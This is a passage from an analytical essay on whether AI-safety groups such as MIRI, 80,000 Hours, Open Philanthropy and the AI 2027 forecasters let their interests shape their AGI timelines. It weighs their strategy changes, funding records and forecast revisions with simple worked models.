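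Shorter timelines probably sped up a move into new research that MIRI would have made anyway. MIRI wrote in 2018 that "haste is essential," but it also had practical reasons for the change. It had new ideas that ordinary software engineers could help with, whereas agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician. It also had more money. MIRI (2017) said it had wanted since 2015 to try several research programs at once when it could support a larger team. By December 2017, it had raised about $3.16 million that year and hired its first engineers for the new work.

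The new work was also an odd response to the forecast, because experiments on today's models become more useful if AGI is likely to resemble today's machine learning. MIRI instead looked for new foundations for AI that would replace gradient descent, the standard training method. It called this "blue sky" research and guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in it. It also continued its work on agent foundations.

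MIRI's explanation was that an AGI built on the same principles as existing systems would be too opaque to make safe, even if experimenters made great progress on robustness. In the example, a group that expects a fast takeoff keeps working on theory until it thinks the chance of early AGI is above 0.9, and MIRI's belief about opacity can have the same effect. So MIRI could accept shorter timelines and keep doing the same kind of research. If MIRI had a convenient belief, it was more likely to be the low opinion of other people's research than the forecast.

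MIRI decided to keep most of its results private because it worried that they might help others build more capable AI. As a result, outsiders couldn't judge how well the new research suited early AGI. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that this danger mattered less if AGI was close, but that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. So MIRI designed at least its secrecy policy to make sense on a range of forecasts.

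### Research that moved too slowly

In November 2018, nobody at MIRI expected the new research to end soon. A year later MIRI was disappointed with the concrete results, and in December 2020 it gave up on the research as its main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) attributed this to less progress than MIRI had expected. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", though he didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

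Soares also tied the decision to timelines. He and Yudkowsky had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly, given how far off they thought AGI was. He didn't announce a new forecast, but timelines can affect a decision even when the forecast stays the same. Suppose a research program should take 10 years and AGI is 15 years away. If the first few years show that the program will take 20, it will finish too late. Slow progress and timelines are therefore part of the same explanation, because progress is too slow only relative to the time left.

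An organization could avoid this conclusion by being too optimistic about its own research instead of its forecast. For 2015 and 2016, MIRI predicted how much progress it would make in each of five areas of theory, on a scale from 1 to 5, and later graded the results. Five of the ten predictions were exactly right, two were too low and three were too high. This doesn't suggest that MIRI was consistently too optimistic about its work, though it did its own grading. Its predictions for 2017 covered only its public research, so there is no similar record for the program that failed.

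After the failure, MIRI scaled back the engineering-heavy program first and continued its older, more theoretical work on agent foundations for more than three years. If timelines alone had decided what to cut, we might have expected MIRI to cut the theoretical work first.

### The turn to policy and the end of the theory team

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, and in January 2024 it announced that its priorities were now policy and communications. Harlan Stewart, who writes its newsletter, said the group changed its priorities because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI research.

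OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had contributed to the pessimism because they were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, although MIRI already had short timelines. In a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. The hope came from the public and policymakers, who had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. An essay by Yudkowsky was the most viewed page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. Short timelines can explain why research looked less promising, but without this response MIRI would have had much less reason to turn to policy instead.

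One staff member publicly dissented. They supported some policy work in the short term but thought MIRI was better at research and should keep a substantial focus on it, including more experiments.

In June 2024, the Agent Foundations team left MIRI, and this time MIRI gave timelines as the main reason. AI had advanced so quickly that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, increasingly doubted that its research could produce significant results in the time available. MIRI considered redirecting the team or hosting it with separate funding, but decided to part ways. This is the best evidence in MIRI's history that forecasts can change work, because a group that adjusts its forecast to protect its agenda wouldn't do this.

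The decision puzzled one reader, who pointed out that the benefit of halting AI is the extra time for other work, such as theory. The running example supports this objection. Suppose MIRI thinks that without a halt there is a 90% chance of AGI within 15 years, which makes theory worth 1 unit. A 10% chance of a long halt raises the probability of late AGI from 10% to 19%, which makes theory worth 1.9 units. So MIRI's new agenda should have made its old one look more valuable. But the money might still have done more good in policy. Soares and Yudkowsky also thought that people shouldn't try to align advanced AI at their current level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced.

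The theorists mostly planned to continue their work. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024), one of the researchers who lost their jobs, wrote that people inside and outside MIRI had advised continuing with roughly the same work. Demski gave this advice, not a forecast, as the reason to continue. Demski might have had longer timelines than Soares and Yudkowsky, or might have agreed with Nesov that theory is worth doing even if time is short.

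MIRI therefore changed its work partly by changing its staff. Some people had also left in 2020, when the organization moved away from the research that suited them. In this way, an organization can match its agenda to its leaders' forecast even if none of its researchers change their minds.

### How long the changes took

MIRI (2024) says that it began retreating from research in late 2020 and 2021 and began turning to policy in 2023. Together with the earlier documents, these dates show roughly how long each change took.

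| Change in belief | Change in work | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter timelines, August 2016 to April 2017 | First engineers hired by December 2017 | 8 to 16 months |
| Disappointment with the new research, by December 2019 | Research scaled back, December 2020 | About a year |
| Little hope left in that research, December 2020 | Turn to policy, 2023 | Two to three years |
| Shorter timelines, by April 2017 | End of the Agent Foundations team, June 2024 | About seven years |

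The seven-year delay looks bad, but it depends on when we start the clock. The change in 2017 was small and may not have been enough to make theory a poor choice. Even the poll in 2023 didn't clearly do so. With the same assumption as before, that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year until it comes, a median of nine years implies a 68 or 69% chance within 15 years. That is almost exactly the break-even point in the example. (The payoffs are invented, so this shows only that a median of nine years doesn't automatically rule out theory.)

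Changing work also has a cost, which can make delay reasonable. People have to retrain, or leave and be replaced. Suppose that a group which switches loses a quarter of the value of its new work. A theory group should then switch to empirical work only when

0.75(1 + 3*p*) > 10(1 − *p*)

which means that *p*, the probability of early AGI, is above about 0.76. An empirical laboratory should switch to theory only when

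0.75 × 10(1 − *p*) > 1 + 3*p*

which means that *p* is below about 0.62. Anywhere between these two points, both groups should keep doing what they are doing. If both put the chance of early AGI at 0.70, they have the same forecast and different agendas, and neither is making a mistake. A theory group whose forecast rises slowly from 0.60 to 0.75 should not change its work at all.

When an organization's timelines change, a delay in changing its work is weak evidence of bias on its own. It would be more suspicious if the organization had said in advance what forecast would make it switch, then found a reason not to when its forecast reached that point. MIRI didn't publish such a threshold.

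### 80,000 Hours

The career advice group 80,000 Hours made a similar change with less upheaval. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it also advised people on pandemics, nuclear weapons, factory farming and other causes. In March 2025 it announced it would concentrate on AGI. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* says that AGI by 2030 is plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. The group also hoped to influence AGI before governments settled their laws.

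The forecast seems to have come first. Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, thanks people who had encouraged the group to ask whether its plans matched its beliefs about timelines. They would have had little reason to do this if the group had adopted its forecast to justify the new plan. Bowerman doesn't say when the staff changed their minds, so the delay could have been anything from months to most of the five years.

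But even before the forecast, many of the group's staff thought that AI was the most important problem, and shorter timelines gave them a reason to do more of what they favored. People in that position might accept evidence for early AGI too readily. However, some of the evidence came from outside the group. Bowerman cites the Metaculus forecast, the research group Epoch's analysis of what might limit further growth in AI, and the views of AI company insiders. The group could choose which forecasts to cite, but it couldn't change them. It also claimed only that AGI by 2030 was plausible, which takes much less evidence than showing that it was likely.

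The change had drawbacks too. One critic, who works on AI full time, pointed to a survey of people in effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to. About 30% of them said they wouldn't have become involved if the movement hadn't focused on the cause they cared about most. Cody Fenwick, who works at 80,000 Hours, conceded that the group might reach fewer of its traditional readers and that this might even reduce its impact on AI, but he thought that saying too little about the urgency would also lose opportunities.

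80,000 Hours gave up less than MIRI did. Its advisers already prioritized people interested in AI, its job board would still list other jobs, and its old articles would stay online, so the main change was in what it would produce next. Its staff could go on giving career advice, whereas MIRI's theorists had to find somewhere else to work. We learn less about a group's honesty from a change that suits most of its staff than from one that forces some of them to leave.

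We would learn more if 80,000 Hours changed back when timelines lengthened. The group says it will have a fairly high threshold for changing its approach again, and plans to identify signs that would show it was going wrong. A reader, untanglerfish, suggested publishing those signs in advance. For example, the group could promise to return to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if models failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. The disruption of switching justifies some reluctance to change back. But a group that adjusts whenever timelines shorten and resists adjusting when they lengthen will end up planning for AGI earlier than the evidence warrants, even if each decision looks reasonable at the time.

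### Changed work, unchanged beliefs

A critic could reply that such changes prove little, since an organization can change its work and still keep the beliefs that its donors and staff expect. MIRI's programs between 2013 and 2024 looked very different, but they all assumed that advanced AI would probably be disastrous unless someone did something unusual. When MIRI gave up on its main research in 2020, it said it was no less pessimistic about other groups' approaches. It may have been right, because one failure can be a sign that the whole problem is hard. But the failure could also have been a reason for MIRI to trust its own judgment of other people's research a little less.

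The reply works less well for donors. In 2020, MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, about $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and roughly $1.1 million from others. Open Philanthropy provided more than two-thirds of the total, and it was a critical supporter. Holden Karnofsky, who later led it, had opened the 2013 meeting by saying that he and the other skeptics often thought MIRI's strategy was bad. MIRI told these donors that the research it had been most excited about had largely failed. The admission was less risky because MIRI had enough money that winter not to hold a fundraiser, but it would need donors again.

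The turn to policy was a bigger risk. MIRI wrote at the end of 2024 that it didn't know how many of the donors who had funded its research would fund communications and policy. It had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It thought the new strategy might be easier to fund because it was simpler to explain. An organization that mainly wanted to please its existing donors would probably have made a smaller change.

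MIRI has also reversed a more basic belief. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that this was wrong, and by about 2003 the organization was working on how to make such an AI safe. But it was only a few years old then and had less to lose by changing course.

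The reply is strongest on timelines themselves. Whenever MIRI revised its forecast in these documents, it moved AGI closer, which makes its cause more urgent. But an honest group would probably have done the same, because AI advanced quickly over these years. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2023 moved their dates earlier too. To see whether MIRI would also move its dates later, we would need a period in which the evidence pointed that way.

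People can also change their work without admitting that the old work was a mistake. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee, giving a personal opinion, called the failed research push "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced essentially nothing. That may be true, since good bets often lose. But most of the research was private, so donors would have had little evidence to check the claim against.

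MIRI's theorists had some reason to want AGI to be far away, but MIRI now campaigns for a halt, which gives it a reason to favor early forecasts. If MIRI's work does bias its forecasts, we should expect them to be too early from now on.

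## Did Open Philanthropy's long timelines steer AI safety funding?

A biased forecast does more damage when a large funder holds it, because many organizations depend on that funder's money. Open Philanthropy, for example, supplied more than two-thirds of MIRI's income in 2020. In December 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting timelines that were much too long control its grants. Several people involved replied publicly, making this the best-documented charge against long timelines.

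### Yudkowsky's charge

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) asked people to refute a criticism he had been making in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had put the median date for AGI about 30 years away and the chance of AI ruining humanity at 10% or less, and that effective altruists, particularly at Oxford, had generally believed the same. He thought these beliefs were badly reasoned, determined funding decisions, and pushed aside saner ones.

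He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the views represented by two reports. One, by Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra, gave a median forecast of about 2050. The other, by Carlsmith, put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%.

Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 that people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of the risk had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He didn't count tolerating internal debate or publicly conceding a 10% chance that AGI would arrive by 2036. He compared that concession to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will sink as early as next week, while someone else shouts for the passengers to get to the lifeboats.

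The charge combines three claims: the forecast was wrong, it determined where money went, and people held it because it was convenient. Each needs its own evidence, since even a biased forecast might have no effect on grants.

### How the biological anchors estimate worked

Cotra's 2020 report, known as "biological anchors", forecasts transformative AI by projecting when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train it. Cotra allowed for better training methods to reduce the computation needed over time.

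Cotra couldn't measure the computation needed, so she estimated it using six comparisons, most of them with biology. The lowest estimate, based on the computation a brain performs in one human lifetime, had a median of about 10²⁸ operations. The highest, based on all animal brains in the history of evolution, came to about 10⁴¹.

A simplified version with invented growth rates shows how much the date depends on this choice. Suppose developers could afford 10²⁴ operations in 2020, this amount doubles every 18 months, and the amount needed halves every three years. The gap then halves every year. If training needs 10³⁰ operations in 2020, the gap starts at a factor of a million and closes after 20 years, in 2040. If it needs 10³⁴, the gap closes after 33 years, in 2053.

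According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's own conservative assumptions moved the median to 2090 and her aggressive ones to 2040. Kokotajlo replaced the inputs in her spreadsheet with ones he thought more accurate and got about 2030. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, one shouldn't admit that the intuition comes first and the inputs second. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. A motivated forecaster could therefore easily have used the method to reach a preferred date, though this doesn't show that Cotra did.

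Cotra soon revised her forecast. In August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT's release, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She wrote that progress had been surprisingly fast, that she had lowered the bar for calling AI transformative, and that she thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough.

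### What Open Philanthropy and Oxford believed

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy and oversaw its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, had published his own forecast in *AI Timelines* on Cold Takes. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Open Philanthropy had also published a report in which Tom Davidson treated AGI as one more ambitious research goal and examined how often such goals succeed.

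| Forecast | Chance by 2036 | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 18% | About 2050 |
| Davidson, 2021 | 8% | After 2100 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | More than 10% | About 2060 |
| Cotra, 2022 | 35% | About 2040 |

Yudkowsky's description fits the first three rows. He was also right that the leadership expected AGI later than Cotra did, at least in Karnofsky's case. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who knew some of the staff, agreed that around 2020 Open Philanthropy's view amounted to a median of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But views there varied, and MacAskill's impression was that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

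The description doesn't fit Oxford well. In 2017, Ord asked well-known staff at the university's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle forecast was 17 years away. MacAskill, whom Yudkowsky had named as a typical Oxford effective altruist, said his own timelines at the time had been wrong but that he didn't speak for the others.

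Ord's exercise was private, so it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's demand for public promotion. One reader found a public example, a 2017 report on existential risk that the institute helped produce for Finland's foreign ministry. It cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, then 23 years away.

### Was the forecast wrong?

The blogger titotal objected that nobody can call these forecasts bad yet, because the events haven't happened. Matthew Barnett added that Cotra had set a very high bar for transformative AI, which would have to make the world economy grow by 20 to 30% a year, about ten times as fast as now. Barnett's own median date for AI that met this bar was still around 2045.

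Still, Cotra's 2020 date was probably too late. Sarma and colleagues report that progress was faster than she assumed and that models of this kind now give about 2030 with updated inputs. The blog Astral Codex Ten credits her with foreseeing the current AI boom, but says a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Karnofsky now thinks transformative AI is more likely than not by about 2031. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, so he now has an interest in early dates. He accepted that his old forecast might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

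Most other forecasts from that time gave later dates. The Metaculus median in 2020 was about 2070, and machine learning researchers surveyed in 2019 said 2060. The policy researcher Helen Toner recalled in an essay quoted by Forethought that before ChatGPT, even "short" timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years.

Cotra's error also looks smaller if we use her probabilities rather than her median. She gave transformative AI an 18% chance of arriving by 2036. If a rival had given it 50%, and it arrives by then, the rival will have assigned the outcome about 2.8 times the probability Cotra did. If it doesn't arrive, Cotra will have assigned the outcome about 1.6 times the probability the rival did. Neither ratio is large enough for the outcome to discredit either forecaster.

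Yudkowsky's own forecasts are harder to score. A commenter pointed to his 2017 bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030 and a half-joking 2022 tweet about whether children conceived that month would live to see kindergarten. These suggested a median of 2028 to 2030, which could turn out to be as wrong as Cotra's. Yudkowsky answered that he had mainly told Cotra that neither of them knew, and that saying "I don't know" was better than giving wrong numbers. That is reasonable advice, but a funder still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for early AGI.

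### Did the forecast decide where the money went?

Karnofsky argued that good decisions need not rest on good forecasts. A trader may think hard about whether to buy a stock and how to hedge the risk without working out a full probability distribution for its future price. Karnofsky likewise tried to spend only as much effort on timelines as his decisions required. Between 2016 and 2022, he spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and whether it was doing the most important of those things. He thought a 10 to 50% chance of AGI by 2036 was more than enough reason to act urgently.

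Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, went further, saying he thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had targeted scenarios with AGI in under 30 years and a risk above 10%, partly because staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. As evidence, he quoted a 2016 essay in which Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area anyway, but that a chance of more than 10% within 20 years was an important reason to give it such high priority. Open Philanthropy still lists this essay among its explanations of why it began funding work on AI risk.

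The essay is good evidence that the possibility of early AGI affected the budget, and it shows that the forecast steered money toward AI safety rather than away from it. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky similarly linked the research behind these forecasts to the very large decisions his team was making. A much shorter timeline would therefore very likely have changed some of those decisions.

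Suppose a dollar spent preparing for early AGI does five times as much good, if AGI comes early, as a dollar spent preparing for late AGI does if it comes late. If we again assume that each doubling of effort adds the same value, a funder should divide its money as follows.

| Chance of early AGI | Share of money for early AGI |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 83% |

With a 20% forecast of early AGI, most of the funder's money still goes to work aimed at early AGI, so Shlegeris could be right. But raising the forecast to 50% would move another quarter of the budget, so Yudkowsky could also be right that the forecast mattered. We would need a breakdown of the grants to tell how much it mattered. Nobody in the discussion provided one, and Shlegeris said he wasn't sure how to define the categories.

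Karnofsky thought a shorter timeline might have led to worse grants. He recalled that many people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, and that some treated the amount of money spent as a goal in itself. He didn't wish Open Philanthropy had followed them, even assuming that AGI was a year away. MIRI itself has since turned to policy, which supports his point about policy, though he was judging his own record.

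Yudkowsky also asked whether Open Philanthropy had promoted shorter timelines in public. The closest example is a message from Karnofsky to the economist Tyler Cowen, which Cowen published in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), eight months before ChatGPT. Karnofsky thought a very fast transition was plausible, and warned that it could be very bad if people like Cowen kept treating it as remote until it was obviously happening. He compared the moment to early January 2020, when people knew just enough about COVID to be highly alert. He was publicizing the danger of early AGI, not a shorter median, so Yudkowsky could fairly compare him to the man in the suit again. Shlegeris answered that the man in the suit was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink early, which the comparison left out.

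### Did grantees adopt their funder's beliefs?

A funder can influence forecasts as well as budgets. Yudkowsky thought grantees would know what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear, and that Open Philanthropy would tend to select people who already agreed with it. He had no estimate of which effect was larger.

Selection alone could tilt a funder's grantees toward its own timelines, even if nobody changes their mind to please it. Suppose half of all applicants expect AGI within 15 years, and a funder with longer timelines approves 20% of them and 30% of the others. Then 60% of its grantees will have long timelines.

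Shah had seen Open Philanthropy's staff try to prevent conformity. While he was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, he asked a staff member for their view on a question. The staff member refused to give it, because they didn't want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. Shah found this frustrating and argued that his group was too opinionated to be swayed.

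This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's memory that the staff had told him which views MIRI should address if it wanted money. Both may be true, since different employees could have behaved differently, and secrecy would have achieved less once Open Philanthropy had published the reports. Shah acknowledged that researchers might have conformed anyway. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he put the chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people at roughly 90%, even without further effort from people like him. That is close to the 10% risk he attributes to Open Philanthropy. He may have reached his estimate independently, or the funder may have preferred groups whose members thought this way. Shah suspected that people deferred to Open Philanthropy more for its reputation for careful thinking than for its money, and that Yudkowsky's followers deferred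 to Yudkowsky for the same reason.

MIRI is a counterexample to the strongest version of the charge, since in 2020 it had both short timelines and Open Philanthropy's money.

As another example, Yudkowsky said that a funder can hire "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term questions, and get back a 1% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter checked the forecasting tournament he seemed to mean and found the figure was at least 5%. The same forecasters expected the largest AI training run of 2030 to cost $100 million, whereas Cotra had predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025 in her report. If they had been copying Open Philanthropy, they would have predicted faster progress. Open Philanthropy also hadn't funded that tournament specifically.

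Yudkowsky replied that the forecasters might have sensed which kind of disagreement was welcome. He noted that when Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays challenging its views on AI, all the prizes went to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk. But the contest was after ChatGPT's release, so by his own rule it shouldn't count. Another commenter said one could just as easily argue that a bureaucracy would want forecasters more extreme than itself, to make its own views look moderate. If both agreement and disagreement with a funder are signs of its influence, we can't use forecasts to determine whether it had any. Yudkowsky conceded that the superforecasters might have been honest and just bad at predicting AI.

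### Was the forecast convenient?

Yudkowsky described Open Philanthropy's staff as earnest but their beliefs as "ultimately self-serving". He thought they had underestimated how hard it is to stop a forecast from drifting toward "what plays well with our funders and friends". The self-interest he had in mind was mainly about staying respectable, rather than protecting a research agenda. Before ChatGPT, someone who took early AGI seriously risked looking foolish, especially to academics.

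The most specific evidence for this is secondhand. One commenter had heard that academics interviewed by Open Philanthropy's staff about funding AI research had dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that the staff worried associating with MIRI would hurt their credibility. The commenter added that Open Philanthropy had once given MIRI $0.5 million rather than $1.5 million because of the signal it would send. If the story is true, it explains why a funder might keep its distance from MIRI, but not why it would believe in a 2050 timeline. The smaller grant could also have reflected honest doubts about MIRI.

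Karnofsky's median of 2060 matched the academics' median in the 2019 survey, but Cotra's was ten years earlier, so a wish to please academics would not by itself explain her forecast. Yudkowsky thought Open Philanthropy had balanced the disapproval of all the people whose opinion it cared about. That could produce a date between those of skeptical academics and those of friends who expected AGI soon, but so could an honest attempt to average informed opinion.

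Karnofsky's choice of advisers counts against the theory. In 2016, he named the three technical advisers he had talked to most about AI: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as close friends, relatively junior, and not representative of researchers in general. A funder trying to impress academics would have done better to cite senior professors. According to MacAskill, close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff were among the many people who had timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017. So pressure from friends may well have favored short timelines.

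The timing of Davidson's later work is better evidence. His report on takeoff speeds, which pointed to earlier dates than Cotra's and to a fast takeoff, came out about two months after ChatGPT but was essentially finished well before it. An engineer who worked on the model confirmed that its basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and testing the results. Shah remembered that Open Philanthropy's investigations of this kind usually took more than a year, including a slow round of expert review. If Open Philanthropy had held the report back until such views became respectable, it would have had to notice the change in opinion, revise its strategy, and polish and release the report in only two months. Shah doubted that a large, dysfunctional organization could have done that.

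This makes suppression unlikely, and Cotra's August 2022 revision is further evidence that staff could publish shorter timelines before short timelines were fashionable. There may still have been a milder bias in 2020, when Cotra was choosing inputs that nobody could check. But the discussion contains no direct evidence of one, such as an early draft with a different date or a colleague's account of seeing her change a number to avoid ridicule.

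Some people close to Open Philanthropy may have had shorter timelines than they admitted. One commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared others would hear that AI was important without hearing that it was dangerous. Another commenter wished that people in this position would publish coded commitments to their forecasts. If this was common, anyone who relied on the public forecasts was misled, because some insiders expected AI sooner. That would be concealment rather than motivated reasoning.

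Concern for reputation can also affect grants without changing anyone's forecast. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, claims this happened at Open Philanthropy from about mid-2023 or early 2024, when its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, became more worried about his public image. By then ChatGPT had made short timelines respectable.

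## Do forecasters revise against their own interest, and which way were they wrong?

Nobody can properly score Open Philanthropy's old forecasts until AGI arrives, but other forecasts are easier to check. Some forecasters publish new dates every few months, so we can see whether they revise their forecasts even when doing so is embarrassing. Others predicted test scores or revenue, which we can now compare with the actual figures to see who was wrong and in which direction.

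### The dates behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Co-author Scott Alexander is the blogger who had objected to Taylor's essay.

The year in the title was earlier than the authors' medians. Eli Lifland, another author, said in a podcast interview (AXRP's *50*, 2026) that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They still thought 2027 was the single most likely year, and added a note saying so in November 2025.

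The table shows when each of them expected AI to match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which gives a history for these two of the five authors. The later dates are approximate and come from the group's regular updates.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons they gave |
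|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Models of progress in coding, and Lifland's doubts about them |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to a model; signs that AI slowed some programmers down; a talk with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with personal adjustments |
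| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster progress on long coding tasks; impressive new models |
| August 2026 | Early 2029 or sooner | Slightly sooner than in April | Better models and evidence; three methods that gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Evidence that progress at Anthropic had sped up |

Part of the change in 2026 may come from a new definition. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group decided that its dates would assume AI companies go as fast as they technically can. Its earlier documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, though some of the authors had not been factoring them in.

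### Moving away from the title year

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Some of this could have happened without a change of mind. If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, the median always stays the same number of years away, so it moves nine months later after nine months without AGI. On that assumption, a change of mind accounts for about 1.7 years of Kokotajlo's shift and 2.75 years of Lifland's.

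These changes were embarrassing. The *Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The essay *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* compared such revisions to Elon Musk's yearly announcements that Teslas would drive themselves within about a year. It accepted that there is nothing wrong with moving a date, but argued that people who keep doing it should rethink their forecast from the beginning.

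The AI 2027 forecasters published the later dates and graded their own scenario. If they had mainly wanted to defend their title, they could have said little until 2027 arrived. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They could have reported 75% or 84% by giving equal weight to each prediction rather than each category, but they thought this was a worse measure.

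We couldn't tell from MIRI's history whether it would ever move its dates later. AI 2027 moved its dates later in the second half of 2025, when progress looked slower than it had predicted.

However, a group that warns about AGI arriving soon can go on doing so with medians of 2030 and 2035. The forecasters also revised when others were doing the same, which is easier than revising alone. Wiblin (2026) describes how short timelines spread through the AI world early in 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and how people then moved their dates back until they were later than before those models came out.

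It is also unclear whether Kokotajlo had more reason to want an earlier date or a later one. The scenario made him well known, and a later date hurt his reputation, which gave him a reason to stay near 2027. But he also hoped for a later date. He said in 2025 that it had been really nice, psychologically, to see his timelines lengthen again, and when they shortened the next year, he wrote that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

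A motivated timeline is defined by how the same person's forecast would change if they did different work, and his career allows a small version of that comparison. His median was already 2029 when he joined OpenAI in 2022, and it fell to 2027 by the end of that year. He left in 2024, and his median was still 2027 in January 2025. Leaving a company that profits from short timelines didn't quickly lengthen his, though he had a different reason to keep them short in his next job.

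Lifland's dates stayed three to four years or more later than Kokotajlo's until at least January 2026, although they worked at the same organization and used much of the same evidence. Lifland guessed on the AI Futures Project's blog that, apart from their choices within the model, the biggest reason they disagreed about coding was "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that current trends led to automated coding sooner. The organization's interests can't easily explain this gap, since both forecasters share them.

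### How much the inputs matter

The August update shows how much room such feelings have. One of its methods estimates when an AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift minus one doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)]

Here *u* is the uplift today and *U* is the uplift at the milestone. Kokotajlo guessed that *u* was 2, *U* was 20 and *d* was five months. The wait is then 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

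Estimates of *u* varied widely. METR, an independent group that measures what AI models can do, had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. It thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees had reported an average of about 4, which was probably too high, according to the update. If we keep Kokotajlo's other guesses, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and an uplift of 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. His guess of 2 was reasonable, but other reasonable guesses would have moved the date by many months.

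The forecasters acknowledged that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their inputs. They tried to choose them before looking at the results, though Lifland had seen some. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when three methods, based on uplift, revenue and the length of coding tasks, gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, so the dates could have agreed because the same hunch guided his choices.

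### The return to 2027

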